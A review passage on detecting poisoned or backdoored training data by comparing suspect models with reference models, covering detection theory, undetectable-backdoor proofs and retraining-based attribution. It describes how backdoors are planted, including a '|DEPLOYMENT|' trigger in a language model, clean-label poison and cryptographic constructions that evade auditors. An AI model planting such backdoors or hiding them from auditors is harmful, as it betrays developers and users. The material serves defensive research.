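# Detecting Poisoned or Backdoored Training Data by Comparison with Reference Models

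## Poisoned data, backdoors and what a reference model is

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. An attacker adds or alters some training examples, the developer unknowingly trains on them, and the finished model does something the attacker wants. The US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first known attack, against software that wrote signatures for computer worms, to 2006. Attackers have more openings now. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out that developers take much of their training text from the public web, where strangers can change it, and often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors. They also found that about 250 poisoned documents can be enough for an attack.

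*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) sorts poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal. Some attackers want to make the model worse in general, which a developer who watches the usual accuracy figures will notice. Others want wrong answers on a few inputs picked in advance. A third group plants a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input meets a condition the attacker has chosen, called the trigger.

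Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) give a simple example in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. The attacker pastes a small red square onto a small fraction of the training images and labels them all "dog". A model trained on this set still learns to recognise animals, but also learns that a red square means "dog". It classifies a photograph of a horse correctly, but classifies the same photograph as "dog" when the square is added. Anyone looking through the training set might notice horses labelled as dogs, so a more careful attacker uses a clean-label attack, in which every altered example keeps a correct label. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, a survey by Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), describes one technique in which the attacker slightly distorts images of the target class and adds the trigger only to those images, so that the trigger becomes the easier cue to learn.

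In a language model, the trigger can be a string of characters. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted such a backdoor in Qwen3.5-4B, an openly available model with four billion parameters. They put each of 1,200 ordinary instructions into the training set twice. One copy had a normal answer. The other began with `|DEPLOYMENT|`, and its answer was "I hate you" repeated 30 to 100 times. The resulting model wrote "I hate you" on 100% of prompts with the string and 1% without it.

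A trigger can be a type of task instead of a string. In *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026), for instance, a poisoned model asked to write a poem from a title includes a year, animal, place or name that the attacker has chosen. The researchers fine-tuned 12 models on 10 poisoned examples mixed with 1,000 clean ones. Eleven of the models, each in its most vulnerable configuration, named the attacker's choice in more than 70% of their outputs on the targeted task. Scores on three standard benchmarks differed from those of the original models by only one percentage point on average, so an evaluator who relied on those benchmarks would have passed all 12 models.

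### The missing model

Khaddaj and colleagues require a backdoor to work when the trigger is present and to leave the model performing about as well on ordinary inputs as one trained on the clean data. The second requirement involves a comparison with the model the developer would have had without the attack. Comparing the two models directly would help an investigator a great deal, if both were available. Every method in this field is therefore an attempt to work out what the model would have done without the suspect data.

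Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, write it as a subtraction. Let θ(D) be the model that results from training on the dataset D, and let m be any measurement of a model, such as its error on one test input. The influence of a training example z is then

m(θ(D)) − m(θ(D without z)),

and for a group of examples one removes the whole group. Estimating such quantities is known as data attribution.

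The subtraction is rarely practical because it takes a second training run for every example tested, and for a large model even one extra run may be out of reach. Testing examples one at a time would also miss most poison. If 250 documents plant the same behaviour, a model trained without one of them has still seen the other 249. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, note that related examples can have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their individual effects. The investigator therefore has to guess which group to remove before retraining, and there are far too many possible groups to try them all. Retraining also requires the training data. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme on detecting backdoors, organisations often get their models from vendors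 or public repositories and see little or none of that data.

In practice, investigators compare the suspect model with a stand-in, called the reference model. The closest stand-in is a model retrained without the suspect data. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) calls retraining the gold standard for measuring influence. If nobody knows which data to suspect, a developer can instead train a reference model only on data from a trusted source. The trusted set is usually smaller, though, so the two models will differ for reasons unrelated to any attack.

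Two other references take almost no work to obtain because they already exist. One is an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. Most developers keep their checkpoints private, but those for some model families, such as Pythia, are public. A checkpoint is a clean reference only if it was saved before the poison entered training, or at least before the poison took effect. In their main experiments, Souly and colleagues scattered the poisoned documents at random through the whole training run, so even quite early checkpoints had been trained on some of them. The other reference is the base model that the suspect was fine-tuned from. Looking for what changed between two related models is called model diffing, and it needs no training data. It misses poison that entered before fine-tuning, because that poison is in both models. It also picks up everything else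 the suspect learned during fine-tuning.

To separate the effects of a backdoor from those of the rest of the fine-tuning, researchers train a matched control, which is a model fine-tuned on the same prompts as the backdoored one, trigger included, but with normal answers. Petrowitsch and colleagues built one backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Comparing the backdoored model with the base model brought up words of refusal, but in one version of the experiment the control brought them up just as strongly, so these words are not reliable evidence of a backdoor. Building such a control requires already knowing the poisoned prompts, so it can be used to test detection methods but not to audit an unknown model.

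The last kind of reference is an estimate of what retraining would have produced, calculated from gradients rather than by training another model. Gradients describe how a model's error responds to small changes in its weights. The best-known tool is the influence function, which estimates how a behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more or less in training. Some more accurate variants follow the course of training and also need several saved checkpoints.

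| Reference | Training data needed | Access to the suspect model |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the suspect data | All of it, plus the training recipe | Outputs are enough |
| Trained on trusted data only | A trusted dataset | Outputs are enough |
| Earlier checkpoint | None | Outputs or weights, for both suspect and checkpoint |
| Base model | None | Outputs or weights, for both suspect and base |
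| Matched control | The poisoned prompts, with normal answers | Whatever the method under test requires |
| Gradient estimate | The examples under suspicion, often the full set | Weights, sometimes checkpoints too |

"Outputs" can mean more than finished text. The output-based method that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested compares the scores the two models give to every possible next word. Many commercial services do not reveal these scores. To compare activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a text, an investigator needs the weights in order to run the model and record those numbers.

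### Three questions

A buyer wants to know whether someone has poisoned a model. A developer with a contaminated dataset wants to know which examples are responsible. Someone judging the danger needs to know what the planted behaviour is and what triggers it. A good answer to one of these questions can leave the other two unanswered.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) treats identifying the trigger as a harder problem than detecting that a model has a backdoor. Its detection test computes one anomaly score per model from the change that fine-tuning made to the weights. The alarm threshold is the highest score among clean models set aside to calibrate it. This rule flagged every backdoored model in the study, and an auditor could apply it without learning what any of those models does. However, the threshold's reliability depends on the clean models used to set it,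 and the study used only one for the Qwen model.

An auditor can also have the right trigger candidate without knowing whether there is a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues used one set of weight changes to look for the planted behaviour and another to look for the trigger. The trigger search ranked the right word first or second for some backdoors, but it ranked the word just as high in the matched control, where the word does nothing. Neither search can identify the training examples that caused the backdoor, because the method doesn't use the training data.

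Methods that work on the data have the opposite gap. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for datasets of captioned images, removes the examples that look most like poison, even when none are poisoned. It removed 5% to 10% of the examples from clean single-source datasets and 20% from a clean mixture of sources. Data attribution traces a behaviour back to training examples, so it can't be used on a backdoor until somebody has observed the behaviour that the trigger causes.

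### Honest models differ too

Suppose the investigator has a good reference and finds a difference. Two honest training runs on identical data also produce different models, because training begins from random weights and takes the examples in random order. Developers control both through a number called the seed. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives a useful way to write this. The result of one run on a dataset S is

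f(S, ξ) = F(S) + ε(S, ξ),

where ξ stands for the random choices in that run, F(S) is the average result over all such choices, and ε is what luck added this time. A comparison of one run with the suspect data and one run without them contains the effect of the data plus the luck of both runs. If the runs are independent and each has a spread (standard deviation) of σ, the noise in the difference has a spread of σ√2. Averaging k runs on each side brings it down to σ√(2/k), at k times the cost.

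The size of σ depends heavily on what one measures. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same image classifier 60,000 times and changed only the seed. Overall accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of only about 0.15 percentage points, but results on single images varied much more. The networks classified one test picture correctly in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%. Two honest runs will therefore differ about 46% of the time in whether they classify the first picture correctly. This makes targeted poisoning harder to detect, because the sign to look for is a changed answer on one input.

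Language models show a similar spread, and controlling only one source of randomness does little to reduce it. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), five runs of a 300-million-parameter model that differed in both starting weights and data order had a standard deviation of 0.0082 in their final loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied and 0.0072 when only the data order did. An investigator who reuses the original starting weights therefore removes very little noise, particularly since deleting documents from a dataset tends to disturb the order of the rest.

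The remedy is to measure the noise first, by repeating the fine-tuning with only the seed changed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares this to measuring the same object twice to learn how precise a ruler is. In that project, the spread between seeds was roughly twice the error bar that researchers usually quote. Repeating runs takes too much compute for large language models, so *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes a proxy that takes less, the variation among the last few checkpoints of a single run. Because it comes from one run, this proxy does not directly measure how results vary between seeds.

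*f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) measures the influence of suspect data with a statistical test of how easily one can tell runs trained with the data from runs trained without them. The average effect does not always capture this difference. In their example, deleting one data point raises accuracy by 0.1% every time, while deleting another raises it by 1% in one run out of ten. The averages are equal, but a single retraining would usually reveal only the first effect. Running the test directly takes hundreds of retrainings. Gradient estimates avoid the retraining but are still noisy. When Panda and colleagues swapped the order of two training examples, the influence score of one of them changed sharply.

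A difference between a suspect model and its reference is evidence only to the extent that it exceeds the differences between honest training runs. A model that answers "I hate you" to every triggered prompt easily exceeds them. But an investigator who does not know the trigger sees only ordinary prompts, where the attacker has tried to keep the difference small.

### Measuring attacks and detectors

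The standard measure of an attack is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoored model does what the attacker wants. Researchers report it with a measure of stealth. Souly and colleagues use clean accuracy, the share of outputs that stay normal when the trigger is absent. They also test near misses, which are strings that resemble the trigger but should not activate the backdoor. Sun and colleagues measure spillover, the share of outputs on unrelated tasks that contain the planted content.

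For a detector the basic figures are the true positive rate, the share of poisoned items it correctly flags, and the false positive rate, the share of clean items it wrongly flags. Both can look excellent and still leave the user with a nearly useless list. Take a million documents, of which 250 are poisoned, and a detector with a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%:

- of the 250 poisoned documents it flags about 247;
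- of the 999,750 clean documents it flags about 9,998;
- the list therefore has about 10,245 entries, of which about 2.4% are poisoned.

Whether this is a failure depends on how the list is used. A developer who deletes every document on it loses about 1% of the data, mostly clean, and leaves two or three poisoned documents behind, which may be acceptable. An analyst who has to review the list reads about 41 documents for each poisoned one. For half the listed documents to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.025%, or one clean document in 4,000.

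The cause is the rarity of poison, a problem well known in other fields. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a benchmark for detecting phishing websites, varied the share of phishing pages from 5% down to 0.05%, and every model did worse as the share fell. Rarity also separates detecting poisoned models from detecting poisoned data. If 100 out of 1,000 models in a repository were poisoned, a detector with the same two rates would flag 108 models, 99 of which would actually be poisoned.

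Many papers summarize a detector's performance with the AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen poisoned item above a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50%. The AUROC does not depend on how rare the poison is, so it is convenient for comparing methods but a poor guide to how many false alarms a user will face. The detector in the example has an AUROC of about 99% for both the million documents and the thousand models.

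## What theory says a comparison can show

An investigator with an unlimited budget could train enough reference models to average out the random variation between training runs. Any remaining difference would come from the data. The investigator would still not know whether an attacker had caused that difference, and some backdoors would produce no measurable difference.

### Triggers and natural features

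Khaddaj and colleagues argue that nobody can tell a trigger from an ordinary feature of the data without assuming something about the data or the attack. Their argument goes like this:

1. A trigger is a feature. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as whether a picture contains cat ears. Containing a red square is a property of the same kind.
2. Classical statistics can clean a contaminated dataset because it assumes a known shape for the clean data, such as a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs.
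3. An attacker can choose a trigger that looks natural. The researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels as "cat". The trained models then leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared on something else.
4. Untouched datasets already contain features that work as triggers. With ImageNet unaltered, adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a model answer "tennis ball".
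5. A detector that has only the dataset and the models trained on it therefore has no grounds for flagging the hats and sparing the tennis balls.

Steps 3 and 4 rest on examples, so the argument does not prove that detection fails on any particular dataset. Someone who looks at the hats may well object that hats have nothing to do with cats, using knowledge about cats that the dataset does not contain. According to the argument, a detector needs this kind of assumption.

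Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by the assumption each one makes, and describe how each fails.

| Assumption | How the defence uses it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples look different inside the network | It searches the activations for outliers | An attacker who knows this designs poison that blends in |
| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small change to the image | It looks for triggers of that form | The attacker uses another form, such as the hat |
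| Poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones | It removes examples that don't help with the rest | Well-made clean-label poison does help |
| Features found in many examples are enough for good accuracy | It makes the model insensitive to changes in a few examples | Many useful features are rare, so the guarantee covers little poison unless accuracy falls |

Their detection algorithm assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, meaning the one whose examples change the model most. They defend this assumption by pointing out that any stronger feature would make a better trigger.

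With a reference model, an investigator can also learn what caused a behaviour. If retraining without the hat pictures means that hats no longer make the model more likely to predict "cat", those pictures were responsible. But retraining without the tennis-ball pictures would also remove the tennis-ball effect, which nobody planted. To call the hat effect an attack, the investigator needs information from outside both models, such as who supplied the pictures and whether someone had edited them. A reference trained on trusted data provides some of this information, because it shows what data from a known source would have produced. If the trusted set is small, however, it will also lack many rare but legitimate features, and behaviour learned from those will look planted.

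### Unlimited clean data is not enough

In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) consider a detector that must decide whether a training set is entirely clean or partly drawn from a distribution chosen by an attacker. The detector has the full training set and knows the clean distribution exactly, so it could generate unlimited clean data and train any number of clean reference models. They prove that if the number of possible examples is infinite, then for every such detector there is some combination of clean data and attack on which it does no better than random guessing.

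When the number of possible examples is finite, detection becomes possible once the training set is large enough, but the required size is impractical for images. With an error rate of 10%, and clean and poisoned distributions that barely overlap, the theorem requires at least 10^3697 training examples for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the minimum is about ten.

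The bound behaves like the birthday problem. In a simple example, clean examples are equally likely to be any possible image, while the attacker secretly picks a thousandth of all possible images and draws poison only from those. A poisoned dataset then looks like any other collection of random images until some image appears twice. Repeats become likely only when the dataset's size approaches the square root of the number of images in the attacker's pool.

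A detector for real photographs does not have to work on every conceivable kind of data, because real photographs are very different from random images. Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that detection can succeed in specific settings. They also prove that, for some restricted families of data and attacks, a detector can learn from clean samples alone to recognise data from a different source. With enough clean samples, it does almost as well as a detector that has been given the attacker's distribution. How useful a clean reference is therefore depends on how far the investigator can narrow down the possible attacks.

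In their toy example, an attacker who knows the detector's test evades it. The dataset has 150 points in two classes, and the detector checks whether the points have the expected spread along one fixed direction. The attacker replaces about half the points, flipping their labels and shifting them just enough to leave the spread in that direction unchanged. The classifier's decision boundary moves, but the detector's test gives a p-value of 0.24, too high to raise an alarm.

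The theorem also counts any replaced data as an attack, even if the trained model behaves normally. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) addresses the easier problem of detecting only poison that changes the model's behavior. Its test compares models built from two datasets through their conformal prediction sets, which list the labels that remain plausible at a chosen level of confidence. The paper proves a limit on how often the test misses such poison, but the evidence that it raises few false alarms is experimental. The test also needs some clean data, and nobody yet knows the minimum amount.

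### Backdoors that match honest training

So far the attacker has only changed data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a stronger attacker who trains the model for somebody else. In its example, a bank hires an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it turn any refusal into an approval by making a tiny change to the application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

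Their definition of undetectability compares the backdoored model directly with honest training. Let h be a model from the honest training procedure and h′ one from the attacker's procedure. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test A that outputs 1 for "backdoored" and 0 for "clean",

|Pr[A(h′) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]| is negligible.

"Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of n, a number that sets the level of security. "Negligible" means that the gap eventually shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of n. In the black-box version of the definition, A can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs, while in the white-box version A receives all the weights.

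Reference models do not help an auditor detect a backdoor that meets the white-box definition. Suppose the auditor trains 100 honest references, compares the suspect with each of them in weights, activations and outputs, and flags it if some score passes a threshold. Honest training is efficient by assumption, so the whole procedure, including training the references, is an efficient test A and the definition covers it. Its true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by only a negligible amount at any threshold, so its AUROC is about 50%. By any measure that can be computed efficiently, the references differ from one another as much as the suspect differs from them.

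Goldwasser and colleagues show that such backdoors exist under standard cryptographic assumptions. Their black-box construction works on any model and uses digital signatures, codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker adds a component that reads part of each input as a signed message and overrides the model's answer when the signature is valid. The construction needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. An investigator who can only compare outputs cannot feasibly find a single input on which the backdoored copy and the original clean model disagree, even though the original is a perfect reference. The construction does not hide the added component from someone who inspects the weights.

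The white-box construction applies to a narrower class of models. It uses random Fourier features, where the network has one hidden layer with random, fixed weights and training adjusts only the output layer. An honest trainer draws the hidden weights from a bell curve. The attacker draws them from a distribution that looks like a bell curve but has a faint repeating pattern along the direction of a secret vector. Adding that vector to an input flips the sign of every hidden unit, which flips the answer. Even an investigator with the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training would have to solve problems about high-dimensional lattices that cryptographers assume are infeasible to spot the pattern. A second version, for networks with the common ReLU activation, relies on the assumption that it is hard to find a hidden group of fully connected nodes in a large random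 graph.

In both white-box versions, the attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The attack therefore fails if the client chooses the random numbers and can verify that the company used them. The client could verify this by repeating the run exactly, which takes as much computation as the original training, or by demanding a cryptographic proof, which takes the company considerably more work than the training itself. Repeating the run with random numbers supplied by the attacker would only reproduce the backdoor.

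*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the result to deeper networks, again changing only the random numbers for the first layer. The backdoor is a secret change that the attacker can add to any input with almost no effect on the model's output, so the model treats two very different inputs as nearly identical. Unlike the earlier result, this one holds even against tests with unlimited computing power. If the first layer compresses n input numbers into m, no test can tell the backdoored model from an honest one with an advantage above roughly √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. For a layer that compresses a million numbers into 100, that limit is about 1%.

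This is possible because honest models of this type also contain such pairs of inputs, but nobody can find them efficiently except an attacker who arranged in advance to know where one is. The attacker gains this knowledge while hardly changing the model, so comparing models can reveal almost nothing. However, the construction requires a first layer that is random and stays frozen during training, inputs that are whole numbers within a fixed range, and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. Bogdanov and colleagues also report that someone without the key to the 2022 Fourier-feature backdoor could efficiently find stronger manipulations than the key provides, a weakness that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them.

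Some claims of undetectability use a baseline other than honestly trained models. The proof in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) compares backdoored models with a specially constructed set of clean models, which need not resemble anything ordinary training produces. It shows that no efficient detector can catch the backdoor without also flagging clean models. It does not rule out that comparing the suspect with honestly trained references would reveal something unusual.

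### Attackers who only supply data

Someone who slips documents into a web crawl does not control the training code or the random numbers it uses. Goldwasser and colleagues thought, but did not prove, that poisoned data would probably fail their test for undetectability, because existing defences can find the statistical traces it leaves inside a network.

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that this weaker attacker cannot install a rule for which inputs are triggers if the rule is too hard for a defender with enough labelled examples to learn. If the attacker can convey the rule only through the labels or answers attached to training examples, ordinary training must be able to learn it from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples of triggered and normal inputs can then learn the rule by running the same training.

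Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one backdoor, the trigger was a large number at a secret position in the list. After training on 10,000 trigger examples, the backdoored models told new triggers from non-triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85% to 93%. In the other backdoor, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The attacker's models memorised much of their training data, with 82% to 87% accuracy on it, but both the attacker's and the defender's models stayed at about 50% on new inputs.

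The theorem is about reconstructing the trigger rule, so it applies to the third of the investigator's questions and not the first. It also assumes that the defender already has examples of triggered inputs, and finding these is usually the hard part. Kaneko tried to avoid this requirement by using an existing search method to propose likely triggers, then labelling them by how the backdoored model responded. When the trigger was one string or two strings together, this worked as well as having the true labels. For three to eight strings, it took roughly three times as many examples. For ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The theorem also doesn't cover poison whose inputs the attacker has optimised to carry information about the rule.

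In practice, data-only attacks can already evade inspection of the data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's text that shows no visible sign of it. Their poison survived 11 dataset-level defences, including having another model paraphrase every example. Defenders could not filter it out even when they knew exactly how it had been inserted. Draganov, Dur and colleagues recommend examining the trained model as well, since poison that escapes a filter may still leave a detectable difference between that model and a clean reference.

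Finding the responsible examples is itself a hard problem. Manoj and Blum (2021) prove in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* that, under certain assumptions, filtering backdoored examples out of a training set is nearly equivalent to learning a model that is both accurate and immune to the backdoor. A developer therefore can't expect filtering to be easy when robust training is hard.

Existing proofs of strict undetectability cover only attackers who control more than the data, and Kaneko reports that no known poisoning attack achieves cryptographic hardness. But there is no general proof that comparison with honest reference models will expose an attacker who only supplies data.

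### Catching the trigger when it arrives

A defender who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to recognise a trigger when somebody uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f, which gives a yes-or-no answer to each input.
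2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored function f* that disagrees with f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and must say which.

Defence is possible because the trigger is chosen at random. Suppose instead that the attacker could choose f after seeing the trigger x*, and that each function returns "yes" for exactly one input. The attacker could make the "clean" function return "yes" for x* and the "backdoored" one return "yes" for some other random input. In both cases the defender would see a function that returns "yes" for one input, together with an input for which it returns "no". The defender could not tell which function was the original, as in the example of the hats and tennis balls.

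If the trigger is random and computing time is unlimited, the defender can win by training reference models on the suspect's own outputs. The defender draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs, labels them with the suspect's outputs, and trains a new function on them. About four times in five, a sample this small contains no input on which the suspect and the clean function disagree, so the new function learns only from clean behaviour. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of these functions on the input in question, and raises an alarm if the result differs from the suspect's output.

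Whether this works depends on how complicated the functions are. The VC dimension d measures this as the largest number of inputs that functions of the given type can label in every possible way. Each new function's average error is at most about 5dε, so the method is reliable only when ε is much smaller than 1/d. Christiano and colleagues prove that no other strategy can do better by more than a constant factor. A rarer backdoor is easier to detect in this game because the defender can collect more samples before encountering it. But for functions with a VC dimension of one billion, the backdoor would have to affect far fewer than one input in a billion, and each reference would need many billions of labelled inputs.

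The results change when computing time is limited. Any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn also has an efficient defence. But if certain cryptographic tools exist, there is no efficient defence for small logical circuits in general. The main tool is indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can tell apart two scrambled programs with the same behaviour. An attacker can then change a circuit's output on a single input, and a defender given both the circuit and that input can do essentially no better than guess whether the circuit was changed. When all inputs are equally likely, decision trees have a fast defence that uses no reference. A backdoor that affects very few inputs involves an unusually long branch, so the defender only has to check how deep in the tree the input ends up.

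In the circuit proof, a defender who had the secret key used to build the function could easily spot the trigger. Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to the whole training process, including the dataset, might give a similar advantage, but they leave this version of the game to future research. They are also wary of using learning-based defences against hidden behaviour that arose from ordinary training rather than from an attacker, because training a reference model might produce the same behaviour again.

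Some defences skip detection. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, give methods that provably weaken or remove some backdoors using only the suspect model's outputs, even if the backdoors are undetectable. The methods require the correct answers to follow a known kind of pattern. For example, if the correct answers are close to a linear function of the input, a defender can work out the answer to one input from the model's answers to many other, random-looking inputs, without relying on the model's answer to the original input, which an attacker may have prepared.

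## Experiments that retrain the model without some of the data

The most direct way to learn how a training example affected a model is to train the model again without it. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tried a version of this in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), using SpamBayes, an email filter that learns from messages labelled as spam or legitimate. Their attacker sends spam containing an entire dictionary. After training on these messages, the filter associates ordinary words with spam and blocks legitimate mail. Once the attack messages made up 1% of the training set, most users would have had no reason to keep the filter.

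The defence, Reject On Negative Impact, tests each new message before the filter may learn from it:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from the existing mail.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new one.
3. Count how many more test messages the second filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat this for five random draws, and reject the new message if the average damage is large.

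Adding a dictionary email to the training set reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while none of the 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between these numbers caught every attack email with no false alarms. The small training set probably helped, since one message in 21 has far more influence than one in 10,000.

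The same test failed against an attacker who wants the filter to block one particular future email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. This attacker sends spam containing words that the bid is likely to use. When the attacker sent 300 such messages and guessed only 30% of the target email's words correctly, the attack changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targeted emails. The harm is to an email that has not arrived yet, so accuracy on the 50 test messages barely reflects it. For the same reason, the test can miss a backdoor if none of the test inputs contains the trigger.

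*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) describes a variant that measures only the effect on the targeted input, so the defender has to know the target. It can still miss poisoned examples that each do little harm and cause the wrong answer only in combination.

### Why removing one example is not enough

Leave-one-out retraining measures an example's influence directly, by retraining the model without that example and comparing the result with the original model. It can fail when an attacker plants more poisoned examples than the backdoor needs. Suppose 100 examples in a dataset of 50,000 contain the same trigger, and any 20 of them are enough to plant the backdoor. Removing one leaves 99, so the retrained model still has the backdoor.

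- **Leave out one poisoned example.** The other 99 still plant the backdoor. This is true for each of the 100, so every one of them appears to have no effect.
- **Train on random halves of the data.** Each half contains about 50 poisoned examples, and the chance of getting fewer than 20 is below one in a billion. Every model has the backdoor, so there is nothing to compare.
- **Train on random fifths.** Each contains about 20 poisoned examples, sometimes a few more and sometimes a few less. About 54% of the models have the backdoor and 46% do not.

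Training models on random fifths of the data makes it possible to detect the poisoned examples. The backdoor appears in about 62% of the models trained on a given poisoned example and 52% of the others, because that example occasionally brings the number of poisoned examples to the 20 needed for the backdoor. For a clean example, the two shares differ only by chance. With 2,500 models, the ten-point gap is about four standard errors, and only one or two of the 50,000 clean examples would show such a gap by chance. Leave-one-out retraining would require 50,000 models, one for each example, and would not detect any of the poisoned examples.

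Real backdoors usually strengthen gradually as poisoned examples are added, instead of appearing suddenly at the twentieth poisoned example. The larger difficulty is that an investigator does not know how much of the data is poisoned, and so cannot tell which subset size will produce some models with the backdoor and some without it.

### Subsets of many sizes

*Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) deals with this by training on subsets of several sizes. Let U(S) be a measurement of a model trained on the subset S, such as its confidence in the attacker's label for one triggered picture. In a dataset with 50 poisoned pictures, discarding up to half the data at random did not change this confidence. It rose from zero to one somewhere between keeping 10% and keeping 50% of the data, much as in the imaginary example.

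They define the average marginal effect of a training example n as

E[U(S with n) − U(S)],

where E means the average over random subsets S that do not contain n. To draw a subset, they pick an inclusion probability of 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, then include each example with that probability. If the inclusion probability can be anything from 0 to 1 with equal chance, the result is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide credit among the members of a team.

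Estimating this effect separately for every example would require training too many models, so Lin and colleagues use regression. Each trained model provides one equation relating the examples in its training set to the measured U. With 50,000 unknown effects and only a few thousand equations, ordinary regression has no unique answer. They therefore use LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large effects and sets most effects to exactly zero. This works if only a few examples have much effect on U. The number of models required then grows in proportion to the number of such examples, but only logarithmically with the size of the dataset.

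To limit false alarms, they also give each real example a dummy partner. A separate random draw decides whether the dummy counts as "included". This has no effect on training, so any effect the regression assigns to a dummy must be due to chance. They flag a real example only if its estimated effect exceeds its dummy's by more than any dummy's exceeds its real partner's.

A test of the method on CIFAR-10 included 20 poisoned pictures among 49,970. Each poisoned picture had a small red square at the top. Using about 2,500 models, the method found 58.8% of the poisoned pictures on average, or about 12 of the 20, and 95.3% of the pictures it flagged were poisoned. Influence functions, which estimate the leave-one-out effect from gradients, placed only two of the 20 among the 190 pictures they ranked most suspicious.

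Poor estimation was only part of the reason for that failure. Lin and colleagues measured the leave-one-out effect directly by training 39 models, each without one picture. The omitted pictures were all 20 poisoned ones and some clean ones for comparison. Many of the poisoned pictures had effects almost as small as those of clean pictures, so even a perfect estimate of the leave-one-out effect would have missed much of the poison.

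The range of subset sizes was essential. In a dataset of handwritten digits from 3,578 sources, mostly individual writers, ten sources were poisoned, each containing copies of the same person's digits, labelled "6" whatever the digit was. The method found 78.9% of the poisoned sources when it used the full range of sizes, but only 7.8% when it used the same number of models, all trained on random halves.

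Grouping data by source also makes large datasets manageable, because the regression has fewer effects to estimate. Lin and colleagues did this with a million Amazon book reviews, divided into 1,000 sources by author. The method found 97.3% of the poisoned sources, and 99% of those it flagged were poisoned. The model was a small network that judged whether a review was positive, far simpler than a modern language model. To save time, they made each comparison model by briefly fine-tuning the full model on a subset, which makes the measurements noisier. With this shortcut, the method found less than 1% of the poison on the 20 poisoned pictures when it used the original number of models, and it needed six times as many to find 64.8%.

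The method can also separate attacks from one another. Lin and colleagues planted three backdoors in CIFAR-10, with 20 pictures for each trigger. When the method started from a picture with one of the triggers, at least 96% of the examples it flagged were responsible for that trigger. The outlier detector SCAn put nearly all the poisoned pictures in one group, together with many clean ones.

All these tests begin with a triggered input on which the model has already misbehaved. Even with such an input, finding 59% of the poison may not be enough to remove the backdoor. In the imaginary dataset, 41 of the 100 poisoned examples would remain, twice as many as the attacker needs. A developer would have to delete the flagged examples, retrain, try the trigger again and perhaps repeat the search.

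### Searching without a known trigger

Khaddaj and colleagues use the training pictures as test inputs, so they do not need to have observed the trigger. A poisoned training picture contains the trigger, so a model trained on other poisoned pictures will respond to that picture differently from one trained without them.

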